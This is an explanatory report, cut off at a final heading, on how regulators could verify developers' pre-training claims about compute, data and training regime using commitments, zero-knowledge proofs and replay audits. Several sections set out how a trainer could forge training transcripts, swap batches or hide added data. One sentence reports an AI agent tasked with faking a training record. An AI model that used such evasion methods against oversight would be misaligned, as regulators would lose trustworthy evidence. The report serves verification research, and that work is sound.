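# Attestations made before an AI training run: what regulators can verify about compute, data and training regime

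## What is declared before a training run, and when each claim can be checked

An ex-ante attestation is a claim about an AI model's training that the developer fixes before training starts and an outside party checks during training. A developer might attest that training will use no more than a stated amount of computation, that the model will learn from one particular collection of text, or that a certain training method will not be used. Regulators want rules for the most capable models, and states may one day want treaties about them, but both are of little use if nobody can tell whether developers comply. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) presents the most detailed technical design so far. Nobody has built it yet. The paper lists thirteen open problems and estimates that a working proof of concept will take about 36 months.

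### What happens in a training run

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and an architecture, the fixed plan of operations that turns input text into a prediction. Training starts with weights that are random or come from an earlier model, and adjusts them in steps. Software splits the training data into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model in batches. In each step, the model predicts each next token in a batch (the forward pass), and the machines measure how wrong the predictions were. They then work out which direction to change each weight to reduce the error (the backward pass), and a rule called the optimiser adjusts all the weights slightly. A large run takes thousands or millions of steps, on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, over weeks or months.

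The final weights depend on the order of the data, the random seeds and the numerical precision of the chips, as well as on the architecture and the data itself, so a complete description of a step (the training specification) has to include them all. The result also depends on the training regime, meaning the kind and order of training. Most large models start with pre-training, which is next-token prediction on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning on smaller, selected material may follow, and so may reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training rewards the good ones.

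Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in all this, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense model, one in which every weight takes part in processing every token, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each weight takes roughly two operations per token in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four in the backward pass. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) calculates that training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

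The number of tokens is the tokens per step times the number of steps, so anyone who knows the compute used per step and can count the steps can calculate the total compute. For example, a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 million tokens per step uses about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per step, or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP over a million steps.

The rule is an approximation and doesn't suit every case. *Apertus* (2025) instead uses a short script to add up the main operations in its open model's architecture, and reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter version. Reinforcement learning needs a different calculation because the model also uses compute to generate the answers it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore counts the compute for three steps: generating the answers, scoring them with a reference model, and updating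 the weights. Only the updates take the full six operations, since the other two steps need only a forward pass.

Developers can also estimate total compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that peak actually achieved. The European Commission accepts either method. In one of its examples, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed. At 40% of peak, the total would be a fifth lower, and a regulator can't tell from a list of chips and hours which percentage is correct.

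### The trainer and the auditor

The trainer runs the training and makes the claims. The auditor, which may be a regulator, treaty body or other third party, checks them. Designers of a verification scheme must choose what sort of cheating the auditor should prepare for, and most of this field follows *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early framework for enforcing rules on large training runs. In that framework, the trainer is a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will try only if it can still appear compliant.

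This assumption makes the auditor's job much easier. The auditor only has to make detection likely enough to deter a trainer with something to lose. A refusal to answer also counts as evidence, as it would in a financial audit. If a trainer breaks the rule openly, whoever enforces the rule must deal with it, and no proof system will help.

Under this assumption, a trainer could still declare one run honestly and conduct another somewhere else. An attestation helps with checking that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats as a separate task from checking that no undeclared uses exist.

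Even an honest trainer has reasons to keep its files closed. The weights, the data and often the architecture are trade secrets, and between rival states they may also be military secrets. The auditor therefore has to check claims about material it mostly can't read, and uses cryptography to do so.

### Fixing a dataset without revealing it

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same string, and even the smallest change gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. A trainer who publishes a file's hash has therefore committed to that exact file, because the hash of any altered version produced later will not match.

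A single hash over an entire dataset would do for fixing it, but to check one document the auditor would then need all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose that the dataset has four documents, A, B, C and D. The trainer hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the pair (the sign ‖ means "joined to"):

- h(AB) = hash of h(A) ‖ h(B)
- h(CD) = hash of h(C) ‖ h(D)
- root = hash of h(AB) ‖ h(CD)

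The trainer publishes only the root. If someone later moves a comma in document C, h(C) changes, which changes h(CD) and therefore the root. Swapping two documents also changes the root, so it fixes the order of the data as well as its content.

The auditor asks to see the third document, C. The trainer hands it over with two hashes, h(D) and h(AB). The auditor hashes C, combines the result with h(D) to get h(CD), combines that with h(AB), and compares the outcome with the published root. If they match, C was in the dataset at that position when the trainer published the root. The auditor does this without seeing A, B or D. Each doubling of the dataset adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a billion documents needs about thirty. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies the same construction for public logs of the certificates that websites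 use to identify themselves.

A plain hash of a document lets anyone who can guess the contents confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the two hashes. A formal commitment scheme, such as the one in *ZKBoost* (2026), prevents this by mixing a secret random value into the input.

A Merkle root can show that a document is in the collection, but it offers no short way to show that the collection contains no documents of a certain kind. It also fixes only a collection on a disk, and does not show whether the chips will ever read it.

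### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

In the example, the auditor had to look at document C. With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer can convince the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The trainer could prove, for instance, that the third document under the published root gets a passing score from a public classifier, without showing the auditor any of the document. An honest trainer can always produce a valid proof, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.

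Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) outline how this works in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The trainer turns each multiplication, addition or table lookup in the computation into an algebraic constraint. It then proves that it knows a set of intermediate values that satisfies every constraint, without revealing those values. The auditor can check the proof in milliseconds to seconds, but producing it takes much longer. The paper gives figures for a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

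The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that full training is even harder to prove because a run is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before. A naive proof of an entire large run is not currently feasible. Peigné and colleagues instead have the trainer prove selected pieces.

A proof also establishes only the statement it encodes. A valid proof that somebody performed a training step correctly on some data is useless to an auditor unless it also establishes that the data are included under the published root and that the starting weights are the declared ones. Most of the work in designing an attestation goes into linking the computation to the declared data and weights.

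### Before, during and after the run

On the day before training starts, the auditor can establish little about the run. It can confirm that a declaration exists, is dated and is well formed, so that a ceiling on compute is an actual number and any classifier mentioned has a fixed hash. It can also confirm that the declaration matches the machines on a trial step. In this test, which Peigné and colleagues call the genesis proof, the auditor chooses the data for one real training step and the trainer proves that the step went as declared. Without this test, they write, the published commitment is only "a signed declaration of intent with no tie to physical work".

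Even with it, the auditor knows about only one step. In the imaginary run above, that step is 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP out of 6 × 10²⁴, a millionth of the total, and the rest has not happened yet. No cryptography can verify that a future run will stay under its ceiling. The auditor might also learn a lot about the dataset by opening some of its documents on the same day, but would not learn whether the run will use it.

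The compute claim can be checked once training is under way. In this design, the proof of each step includes a running total, which is the previous total plus the compute used by the new step, and a proof that this total is at or below the declared ceiling. If the imaginary trainer has declared a ceiling of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it can prove 1,166,666 steps, and no valid proof exists for the next one. The trainer could still run the chips past that point but could no longer appear compliant, which is what matters to a covert adversary.

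The running total takes the compute for each step from the training specification, so it is accurate only to the extent that the machines follow that specification. Spot checks on randomly chosen steps test whether the machines are following it. Each check gives firm evidence about the part it examines and statistical evidence about the rest.

This kind of running check suits quantities that can only increase, such as operations, tokens, steps, or steps of a particular kind. Once one of these exceeds its limit, the auditor can report a violation without waiting for the run to end, because the quantity cannot fall back. The auditor can check a claim about the exact final total only after the run has finished.

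Other properties, such as a benchmark score, do not exist until training is over. A trainer can promise in advance that the finished model will score below some mark on a test of dangerous skills, but the auditor can't check this until the weights are final. Peigné and colleagues class such claims as ex-post attestations. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) shows how one can work. The auditor names the measure, and the trainer commits to the finished weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the operations that the system covers took 131 seconds. The proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimiser, so it covers the model but not its training, and a trainer who had gone far over a compute ceiling could still pass.

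Many of the properties people care about most are not much easier to check later. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify directly.

An attestation made before a training run is the trainer's promise, written so that it can be checked later. No one has verified it when it is signed, so a rule that treats it as verified fact gives the trainer credit for a run that no one has observed yet.

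### Three classes of claim

Peigné and colleagues sort claims made before a training run into three classes: compute, training regime and data content. A compute claim might be "this run will use at most 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP", or a similar limit on tokens or chip-hours. A regime claim might be that the run will use only next-token prediction, with no reinforcement-learning phase. A data claim might be that a named public classifier flags fewer than one in a thousand of the training documents as describing how to make pathogens more dangerous. Shavit listed much the same properties in 2023, along with a fourth, benchmark performance.

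Compute, regime and data claims each take up a short line in a declaration, but they need different evidence. To check a compute claim, the auditor needs the specification and a count of steps. For a regime claim, the auditor has to know what operations the specification contains, and that the machines performed those and no others. For a data claim, the auditor has to examine the documents themselves, using a sample, a classifier that makes mistakes, and a statistical argument from the sample to the whole. All of these remain research problems to some degree. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of training data and of compute workloads among the things that nobody yet knows how to do well.

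A claim can also be true and still fail to serve its purpose. Baker and colleagues stress that proving a run used fewer than some number of operations does not show that the number was a sensible limit.

### What today's rules rely on

Compute is the only class of claim that current law already uses, and the evidence for it is the developer's own report. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission when they are developing a model in the Act's most heavily regulated tier, which starts at about 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission lets them estimate the compute by any method, provided that in their "best judgement" the result is accurate to within 30%, and expects them to document their assumptions. A developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

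The Commission can request information and impose fines, so a false report carries some risk. But Peigné and colleagues observe that enforcement rests on self-reporting because no technical means exists to check a claim about a training run against the run itself.

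## Why the declaration must come before the run

The main argument for making the trainer commit before the run is that researchers have found weaknesses in checks that rely on records requested after training. They have designed such checks since at least 2020. Some trainers might prefer them to an advance declaration, since plans can change in the middle of a run.

### Re-running parts of a finished run

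*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes an early version of this approach. The trainer puts everything that determines the run into a Merkle tree and signs the root. This includes the architecture, the settings, a hash of each piece of data, the order of the data, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The auditor later picks some segments between checkpoints, repeats the training in them and compares the results. The trainer must not know beforehand which ones the auditor will pick.

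An auditor who checks only a sample can miss a lot. In one of Berghoff's examples, a trainer lies about five of a run's 2,500 segments, the auditor re-runs 50, and the trainer escapes detection about 90% of the time. Those five segments can also hide more than five segments' worth of training, because a trainer can declare a normal number of steps for a segment that contained far more. The auditor can't be sure how many steps a segment contained without re-running it.

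*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar scheme for settling disputes over who owns a model. During the run, the trainer regularly saves the weights, along with a list of the data in each batch, hashes of those data, and settings such as the size of each adjustment. If a thief copies the weights and claims to have trained them, the real trainer can produce this record, called a training transcript.

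The auditor first uses a standard statistical test to check whether the starting weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. It then measures how far the weights moved in each segment and picks the segments with the largest moves in each pass through the data. Honest training tends to move the weights in small steps, so a faked jump is likely to be among the segments picked. For each one, the auditor loads the saved weights, trains on the listed data, and accepts the segment if the result is within a set distance of the next checkpoint. It has to allow some distance because chips introduce small rounding differences, so two honest runs of the same segment don't give identical weights.

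Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to stop a cheat from faking a training transcript with less computation than the original training took. The cheat is assumed to have the finished weights and the dataset, but not the random choices made during the run. They argue that working backwards from the finished weights to a believable start takes at least as much computation as training. But later researchers produced false transcripts that passed the original checks. Shavit describes the methods in this field as heuristic, with no proof that they are secure.

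A trainer hiding a violation from a regulator is also better placed than a thief, because it has performed the real run and needs to change only the incriminating parts of a genuine transcript. It may be willing to spend more than the original training cost to avoid being caught.

### Different data, the same update

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of opponent, starting from privacy law. Under the EU's right to be forgotten, a person can ask a company to remove their data, and the company may then claim to have retrained its model without it. The paper examines whether a transcript could prove that claim when the company holds every checkpoint of the original run.

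The difficulty comes from averaging. For each document in a batch, the backward pass yields a gradient, which shows how fast the error on that document rises with each weight, but the optimiser uses only the average:

new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient of the batch

Suppose a model has a single weight and trains on batches of two documents. If the gradients are 2 and 4, the average is 3. Gradients of 1 and 5 from two other documents also average 3, so either pair changes the weight by the same amount. Nobody can tell from the new weight which pair the trainer used.

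A real model has millions or billions of weights, which makes a matching batch much harder to find. But the auditor must tolerate small differences, so a substitute batch only needs to match approximately. Thudi and colleagues prove that such substitutes exist for a common form of training, under what they consider realistic assumptions about how people collect datasets. They also demonstrate the substitution in experiments on standard models and datasets.

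They call this forging. Write a transcript as a list of checkpoints w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, with the batch xᵢ used at each step. A forged transcript keeps every checkpoint and replaces the batches with others, x̃ᵢ, such that each step still passes:

distance between wᵢ₊₁ and the result of training wᵢ on x̃ᵢ ≤ tolerance

All the checkpoints are genuine, and an auditor who re-runs a segment with the false batches gets an acceptable result. So neither the final weights nor the full sequence of checkpoints can prove that the trainer left a document out. Thudi and colleagues compare the transcript to an album of photos taken while building a Lego castle. A thief would have to rebuild the castle to get such an album, but the builder already has one and can retouch a few pictures.

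The result rules out treating matching checkpoints as proof that data wasn't used in training, but it doesn't show that every false list of data is easy to construct. The paper leaves open how small the tolerance should be in practice, and notes that a forgery that passes one checking scheme may fail another. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an audit has to cover the process that produced the model, and suggest cryptographic proofs of the computation as one way to do this.

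This kind of forging also depends on timing, because the trainer can find a substitute batch only once it knows the weights before and after the step it wants to disguise. A trainer that committed to its batches before learning those weights can no longer swap one batch for another.

### Committing before the path is known

Shavit built an argument for advance commitment on this point. In his framework, the chips record fingerprints of the weights in their memory at random moments, and the trainer must later supply a transcript that leads to those weights. He calls the task of showing that the transcript is the original one "proof-of-training-transcript". A good protocol would be quick to run and would make any convincing fake extremely expensive. He left the design of a provably secure one as an open problem, but proposed that the trainer commit to part of the transcript in advance. The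 reasoning goes as follows:

1. Before the first training step, the trainer fixes its settings and its batches of data, and the chip's firmware logs a hash of them.
2. Training starts. At a random moment, the firmware logs a hash of the weights then in memory.
3. The log shows that the trainer chose the settings and data before the chip took this snapshot.
4. When it chose them, the trainer didn't know which weights the run would pass through, because nobody had calculated them yet. It also didn't know when the snapshot would come.
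5. A false transcript has to lead to the weights in the snapshot, so the trainer would have had to design it around numbers it didn't have.

A trainer could still declare one dataset and train on another, but the snapshot would not match the declaration, and the trainer could not change the declared data afterwards to make it match.

Committing early also means the trainer has to settle on its transcript without knowing which tests the auditor will use, so the auditor can build up a secret collection of them. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

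The fourth step of the argument has a gap, because a trainer that had already rehearsed the run on other machines would know roughly which weights to expect. Rehearsal might double the cost, but Shavit assumes that some trainers would pay double to hide a violation. Committing to the data is therefore not quite enough, and the run's starting point matters too.

He also wants the initial weights to come from a known pseudorandom generator and a short seed. The generator is a program that expands a short number, the seed, into a long list of random-looking numbers, and the same seed always produces the same list. Without this rule, the simplest way to fake a transcript would be to include no training at all and claim that the weights in the snapshot were the random starting weights. A trainer could also hide the size of a long run by reporting it as several short ones, each "initialised" with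 the final weights of the one before.

Under the rule, the auditor generates the starting weights from the seed and compares them with the declared ones. A 32-bit seed, for example, allows only about four billion sets of starting weights, and the chance that any of them is a useful trained model is negligible. This check is much stricter than testing whether the weights look random. A run that openly starts from a trained model can't pass it and needs separate evidence about where that model came from.

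Committing to training data in advance suits pre-training best, because the text exists before the run begins. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data during the run, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the method to this kind of training.

### Testing a committed dataset on real models

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned part of this into a protocol and tested it. Their goal is "proof-of-training-data", in which the trainer convinces the auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular model. The check should hold up against any method of cheating that takes a feasible amount of compute. They assume the auditor may see the data, weights and code, and leave confidentiality to later work.

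In their protocol, the trainer can't choose the seed freely. It hashes every document, joins the hashes together with a short number r, and hashes the result:

seed = hash of h(d₁) ‖ h(d₂) ‖ … ‖ r

The 32-bit number r lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data. Public generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. If the trainer changes a single character in one document, the seed, starting weights and order all change.

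This largely closes the gap left by rehearsal. Suppose a trainer has rehearsed a forbidden run and wants to construct an innocent dataset that would produce the same weights. The trainer would have to adjust the innocent documents until they fit, but every adjustment changes the declared starting point and document order, which undoes the fit. Choi and colleagues argue informally, without claiming a proof, that finding a match this way would take an infeasible number of attempts.

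The auditor also needs a cheap way to tell whether the trainer followed the declared order. Choi and colleagues found that language models fit the text they have just read slightly too well, and that this effect then fades. They measure it as

memorisation of a document = average error on held-out documents − error on this document

where the held-out documents are ones that the trainer sets aside and never trains on. If the model really read a document in the tenth segment, its score should jump at the tenth checkpoint.

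They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run took 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, because Pythia's developer had released the exact order of the training data. On average, memorisation peaked at the checkpoint right after the model had read the text. The effect was clearer in larger models. It became faint late in the training of the smallest Pythia model but was still visible at the end for the largest. This is encouraging for frontier models, though they are far larger than any model tested.

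A trainer might claim to have used documents that it actually skipped. To detect this, the auditor measures how much each document's memorisation score rose during a segment and sets a threshold that a tenth of held-out documents fall below. If the model trained on everything in the segment, very few of the segment's documents should fall below that threshold. If the trainer skipped half of them, about 5% should, because skipped documents behave like held-out ones. Dividing 5% by 10% gives an estimate that half were skipped.

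Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with 5%, 50% and 95% of the data left out. The test used only 1% of the training data and consistently separated the honest segments from all three. It worked less well on the smallest Pythia model. The estimate is an upper bound on what the trainer omitted, so a high value is a reason to re-run the segment but doesn't prove cheating by itself.

**Added data.** Undeclared additions matter more for most safety rules, and the memorisation test did not detect them, because the auditor can't test the model's memory of documents the auditor doesn't know about. In the experiments, one segment of the GPT-2 run received either 50% extra text from the same source or 5% extra from GitHub, a site that hosts computer code. In both cases the weights moved unusually far during that segment, and re-running the segment gave results clearly outside the normal variation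 between honest runs.

The smaller addition was about 25 million tokens, or 0.3% of the whole run, which is enough for 25,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Enforcing a rule against a handful of dangerous documents would require a test thousands of times more sensitive. Choi and colleagues say their checks would almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items. The checks would also miss a modest addition confined to a few segments, and they can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

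The paper's widely quoted figure of 1.3% of the original training compute covers only the new tests. The auditor calculates the model's error on four samples, each as large as 1% of the data, and measuring an error takes about a third as much compute as a training step on the same text. That gives 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3%. Re-running segments takes additional compute. In the GPT-2 experiment, re-running one of the 18 segments would add 5.6%. Since only re-running exposed the additions, an auditor looking for forbidden data should plan to use much more than 1.3%.

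### Keeping a record instead of making a plan

An advance declaration could be unnecessary if the trainer kept a reliable record while training and could not rewrite it later. Liu and Sharma (2026) built such a system in *Training Witnesses*, mainly to help researchers trust each other's results. The trainer doesn't have to list its data in advance. At each step, software running beside the training program records a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the batch before the update, then a fingerprint of the new weights after it. The software signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so altering an earlier entry breaks the chain.

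The software then uses the entry to decide at random whether to replay the step. The trainer has committed to the batch and the result before it learns the outcome, so it can't cheat only on the steps that won't be replayed. In the tests, the software replayed about 1% of steps. If replaying a false step always exposes it, a trainer that falsifies one step has about a 99% chance of going undetected, but a trainer that falsifies 300 has only about a 5% chance.

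Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With the system, training the largest took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. The system almost always detected added, omitted and substituted data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. It detected additions far better than the statistical tests of Choi and colleagues, although that comparison is a little unfair, because their protocol relies on re-running to catch additions. An auditor can also search the record to check that a particular passage is not among the recorded data, which checkpoints alone could never show.

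A record like this can therefore be better evidence of what the chips read than a plan is. It could also suit data that nobody can list in advance, though the experiments covered only pre-training. But the system still depends on some commitments made at the start. The first entry fixes everything except the choice of data: the initial weights, the optimiser's internal values, the program that performs each update, and a one-use number that ties the record to a single attempt.

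That freedom weakens the defence against forging. Choi and colleagues rely on the trainer choosing its data before it knows the weights. With a running record, the trainer knows the current weights each time it picks a batch. It could privately test a forbidden batch, look for permitted data with nearly the same effect, then train on that data and record it. The entry would be accurate, and every replay would match it. Nobody has shown that this would be practical for a large model, but fixing the dataset in advance would prevent it and a running record does not.

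The system also does not establish where the initial weights came from. Auditors could fix this by adding Shavit's rule about seeds. A harder problem is that the recording software runs on the trainer's own machines. Its code is deliberately scrambled, and the record is secure only if the trainer can't extract the software's keys or imitate it. Liu and Sharma did not commission a full security audit, but they did give the software to an AI agent and told it to produce a false record. The agent failed after eight hours, which is weak evidence about what a state or a large company could do in months. By contrast, an auditor who receives a hash before the run knows when the trainer committed to the data without having to trust any of the trainer's machines.

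An auditor can combine the two methods by requiring the seed, the training program and all limits before the run starts, while letting the trainer commit to its data in large portions, each before training on it. Choi and colleagues describe such an extension, with a new seed and a new random order for every portion. It works as long as each portion is too large for the trainer to try every possible order. This barely weakens enforcement of a compute ceiling, because the ceiling applies whatever the data are. Rules about content become harder to enforce, since the auditor can no longer examine the whole collection before training begins and may discover a forbidden document only after the model has learned from earlier portions.

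## Writing the declaration

A declaration has to be precise enough for a program to check. One with only the words "a standard architecture with standard settings" would leave hundreds of choices open. Peigné and colleagues provide a schema, a template for everything a training specification must contain. The program that checks the trainer's proofs rejects any operation that the schema can't express.

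### The training specification

The longest part of the specification lists the model's layers. For each layer, the trainer enters the operations in the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. Most of these are matrix multiplications, which the trainer describes with three numbers, m, k and n. Multiplying an m × k grid by a k × n grid takes m × k × n multiplications and about as many additions. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass, one that passes the error back to the previous layer and one that gives the gradients for the layer's own weights. The backward pass therefore takes about four operations per weight, and the forward pass takes two. With these entries, anyone who holds the specification can count the compute in a step instead of estimating it. Other entries cover attention, through which each token draws on earlier ones,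 and simpler functions that work on one number at a time.

The trainer then names the optimiser and its settings. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights and usually follows a schedule over the run.

The declaration needs several entries for numerical precision because chips round after every addition, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Sums in a real run have thousands of terms. The trainer declares the number format for the weights (often BF16, which uses 16 bits), the format for running sums (often the more precise FP32), the rounding rule, the order of addition, the type of chip, and the versions of the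 routines that do the most computation.

The order of addition also matters across chips. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so trainers split the layers, the grids inside them and the data across thousands of chips, which combine their partial results. Doubling the number of chips can therefore change the weights slightly, even if nothing else changes. The specification records how the trainer divides the work, which chips belong to which group, and the order in which each group adds its results.

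For data loading and random seeds, the schema names the entries but doesn't break them down. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, show what a complete version could look like. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters so that outsiders could replay any step exactly. Their data order depends only on a seed and a list of the files:

1. One random generator picks the source of the next document, such as web text or code, in declared proportions.
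2. A second generator shuffles the files within each source.
3. A third shuffles the documents within each file.
4. The software joins the documents into one long stream and cuts it into pieces of 4,097 tokens.

The software shares out the pieces among the chips only after this step, so the order of the data stays the same if the cluster grows or shrinks. Donaghy and colleagues also found that a seed isn't enough by itself, because different makes of chip produce different random numbers from the same seed. They avoid this by calculating each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. Peigné and colleagues require the trainer to register every source of randomness in the run. Their proofs don't certify anything the trainer doesn't register.

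### The combined commitment

The trainer combines the specification with three other items and publishes one fingerprint for all four:

commitment = H( H(specification) ∥ root of initial weights ∥ root of dataset ∥ H(claims) )

H is the hash function. The specification and the claims are short files, so one hash is enough for each. The initial weights and the dataset are large (the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model are about 810 gigabytes in BF16), so the trainer uses Merkle roots for them. The outer hash binds the four together, so the trainer can't later combine the same data with a more lenient list of claims.

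To reveal only the claims, the trainer gives the auditor the claims file and the other three inner values, and the auditor recomputes the commitment from them. Those three values are short strings, and the auditor learns nothing else about the model's design or data.

The root of the initial weights shows which weights the run started from, but not where they came from. Shavit's rule that initial weights must come from a short seed would establish their origin, but the basic design doesn't include that rule. Peigné and colleagues list proof of origin as a later upgrade, which still needs an exact public definition of how the generator produces the weights.

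A smaller weakness of the plain hash of the specification is that many models have similar designs, so a rival might guess the specification and check the guess against the hash. The training seeds in the specification would prevent this if they were long and secret, but a 32-bit seed would be too short. Adding a long random value to the file would be safer.

### Public limits and private details

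Peigné and colleagues give four example entries for the claims list: a maximum total FLOP, a maximum number of steps, the training regime, and the fingerprint of a classifier used to filter data. The fingerprint stops the trainer from substituting a more lenient classifier later. It sets no limit by itself, so the list also needs a line stating the maximum share of documents the classifier may flag.

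The limits are public, while the specification, weights and data stay private. Hiding the specification is unusual. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training generally don't hide the training procedure, because the proof or the public checking program encodes it. The newer design avoids this by using one general checking program for every model, which reads the specification as a private input.

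Outsiders can still infer the number of layers from the published record, and the proofs include a public running total of compute. Dividing the increase in that total by the number of steps gives the compute per step, which would also reveal when the trainer doubled the batch size. The paper is inconsistent about whether the training schedule is private. The schema puts the optimiser's settings in the private specification, but the formal security definition treats the schedule and the number of steps as public, so a regulator would have to choose between them.

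### A declaration for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's 405-billion-parameter model in unusual detail, enough to draft a realistic declaration. Meta made no such declaration, and the limits below are invented.

The usual rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. A ceiling needs a more careful count, because the rule covers only operations that involve weights. Attention also compares tokens with one another, and the cost per token grows with the length of the text. With Meta's layer sizes, this adds about 4% for texts of 8,192 tokens and about two-thirds for texts of 131,072. Meta used about 800 billion tokens to extend the model to these longer texts. The count then becomes:

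- main stage, including attention: 3.95 × 10²⁵
- long-text stage, with every text at the maximum length: at most 0.32 × 10²⁵
- total: at most 4.27 × 10²⁵

Adding a margin of about 5% gives a ceiling of 4.5 × 10²⁵. If the trainer had instead added 5% to the headline figure, it would have reached its ceiling early in the long-text stage without doing anything wrong. The margin also makes the ceiling less useful to the auditor, because the trainer could process about 900 billion more tokens without exceeding it. Doing so would take a third of the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model.

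| Part | Entry | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 126 layers, 16,384 numbers per token, 128 attention heads | No |
| Optimiser | AdamW; learning rate rises to 8 × 10⁻⁵ over 8,000 steps, then falls to 8 × 10⁻⁷ over 1.2 million | Unclear |
| Precision | BF16, with gradients added in FP32; fixed order of addition | No |
| Parallelism | 16,384 chips: layers in 16 groups, each layer split 8 ways, 128 groups working on different data | No |
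| Data loading | 4 million tokens per step, then 8 million after 252 million tokens and 16 million after 2.87 trillion | No |
| Seeds | One master seed and a list of every random component | No |
| Initial weights | Merkle root | Root only |
| Dataset | Merkle root of all documents, including the long texts | Root only |
| Maximum compute | 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| Maximum steps | 1.27 million (about 1.2 million planned, plus 5%) | Yes |
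| Regime | Next-token prediction only | Yes |
| Data filter | Fingerprint of a named classifier; at most 1 in 1,000 documents flagged | Yes |

The schema would need additions to describe this run. A specification describes one kind of step, but Meta's run used three batch sizes, several text lengths and more than one arrangement of chips, so the trainer would need several specifications and a timetable for switching between them. The schema has no entry for how Meta divided long texts among chips, or for its rule that tokens in one document can't draw on another document in the same sequence. Meta also averaged several checkpoints to produce the final pre-trained model. Averaging isn't a training step, so the declaration would have to cover it separately, or the released weights would not match the end of the verified run.

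### Runs that change course

The main practical objection to these declarations is that trainers often change their plans during a run. *OPT* (2022) and its public logbook record that the error sometimes shot up while Meta was training OPT-175B. The team responded by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. It also lowered the gradient clipping threshold, which caps the size of each adjustment, from 1.0 to 0.3. Hardware failures caused an estimated 70 or more automatic restarts.

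*BloombergGPT* (2023) describes the training of a language model for finance. When progress stalled late in the run, the team cut the learning rate to two-thirds of its value at step 115,500, then halved it at steps 129,900 and 137,100. At step 129,900 it also introduced dropout, which randomly switches off part of the model during training. The team stopped at step 146,000 but chose the checkpoint from step 139,200 as its final model.

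Training has since become more stable. Meta saw few spikes in the error during the Llama 3 run and never had to intervene to correct one. But it did change the data during training. It increased the share of non-English text and mathematics, cut back on material it had come to consider low-quality, and added more recent web pages. The run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period. Of these stops, 47 were planned, some of them to update the configuration or dataset.

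Data changes remain common, and some developers now plan them in advance. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases, the second with an updated mix of data. After reinforcement learning, the team tested the model for remaining weaknesses and chose a final round of training examples to fix them, so nobody could have listed those examples before the run. A much smaller model, *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), went through both of its training stages without a restart, and its developers changed the data at the planned switch between them.

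Peigné and colleagues don't give a procedure for changing a declaration during a run. There are three obvious remedies, and a workable scheme would probably use all of them.

### Declaring a rule instead of a value

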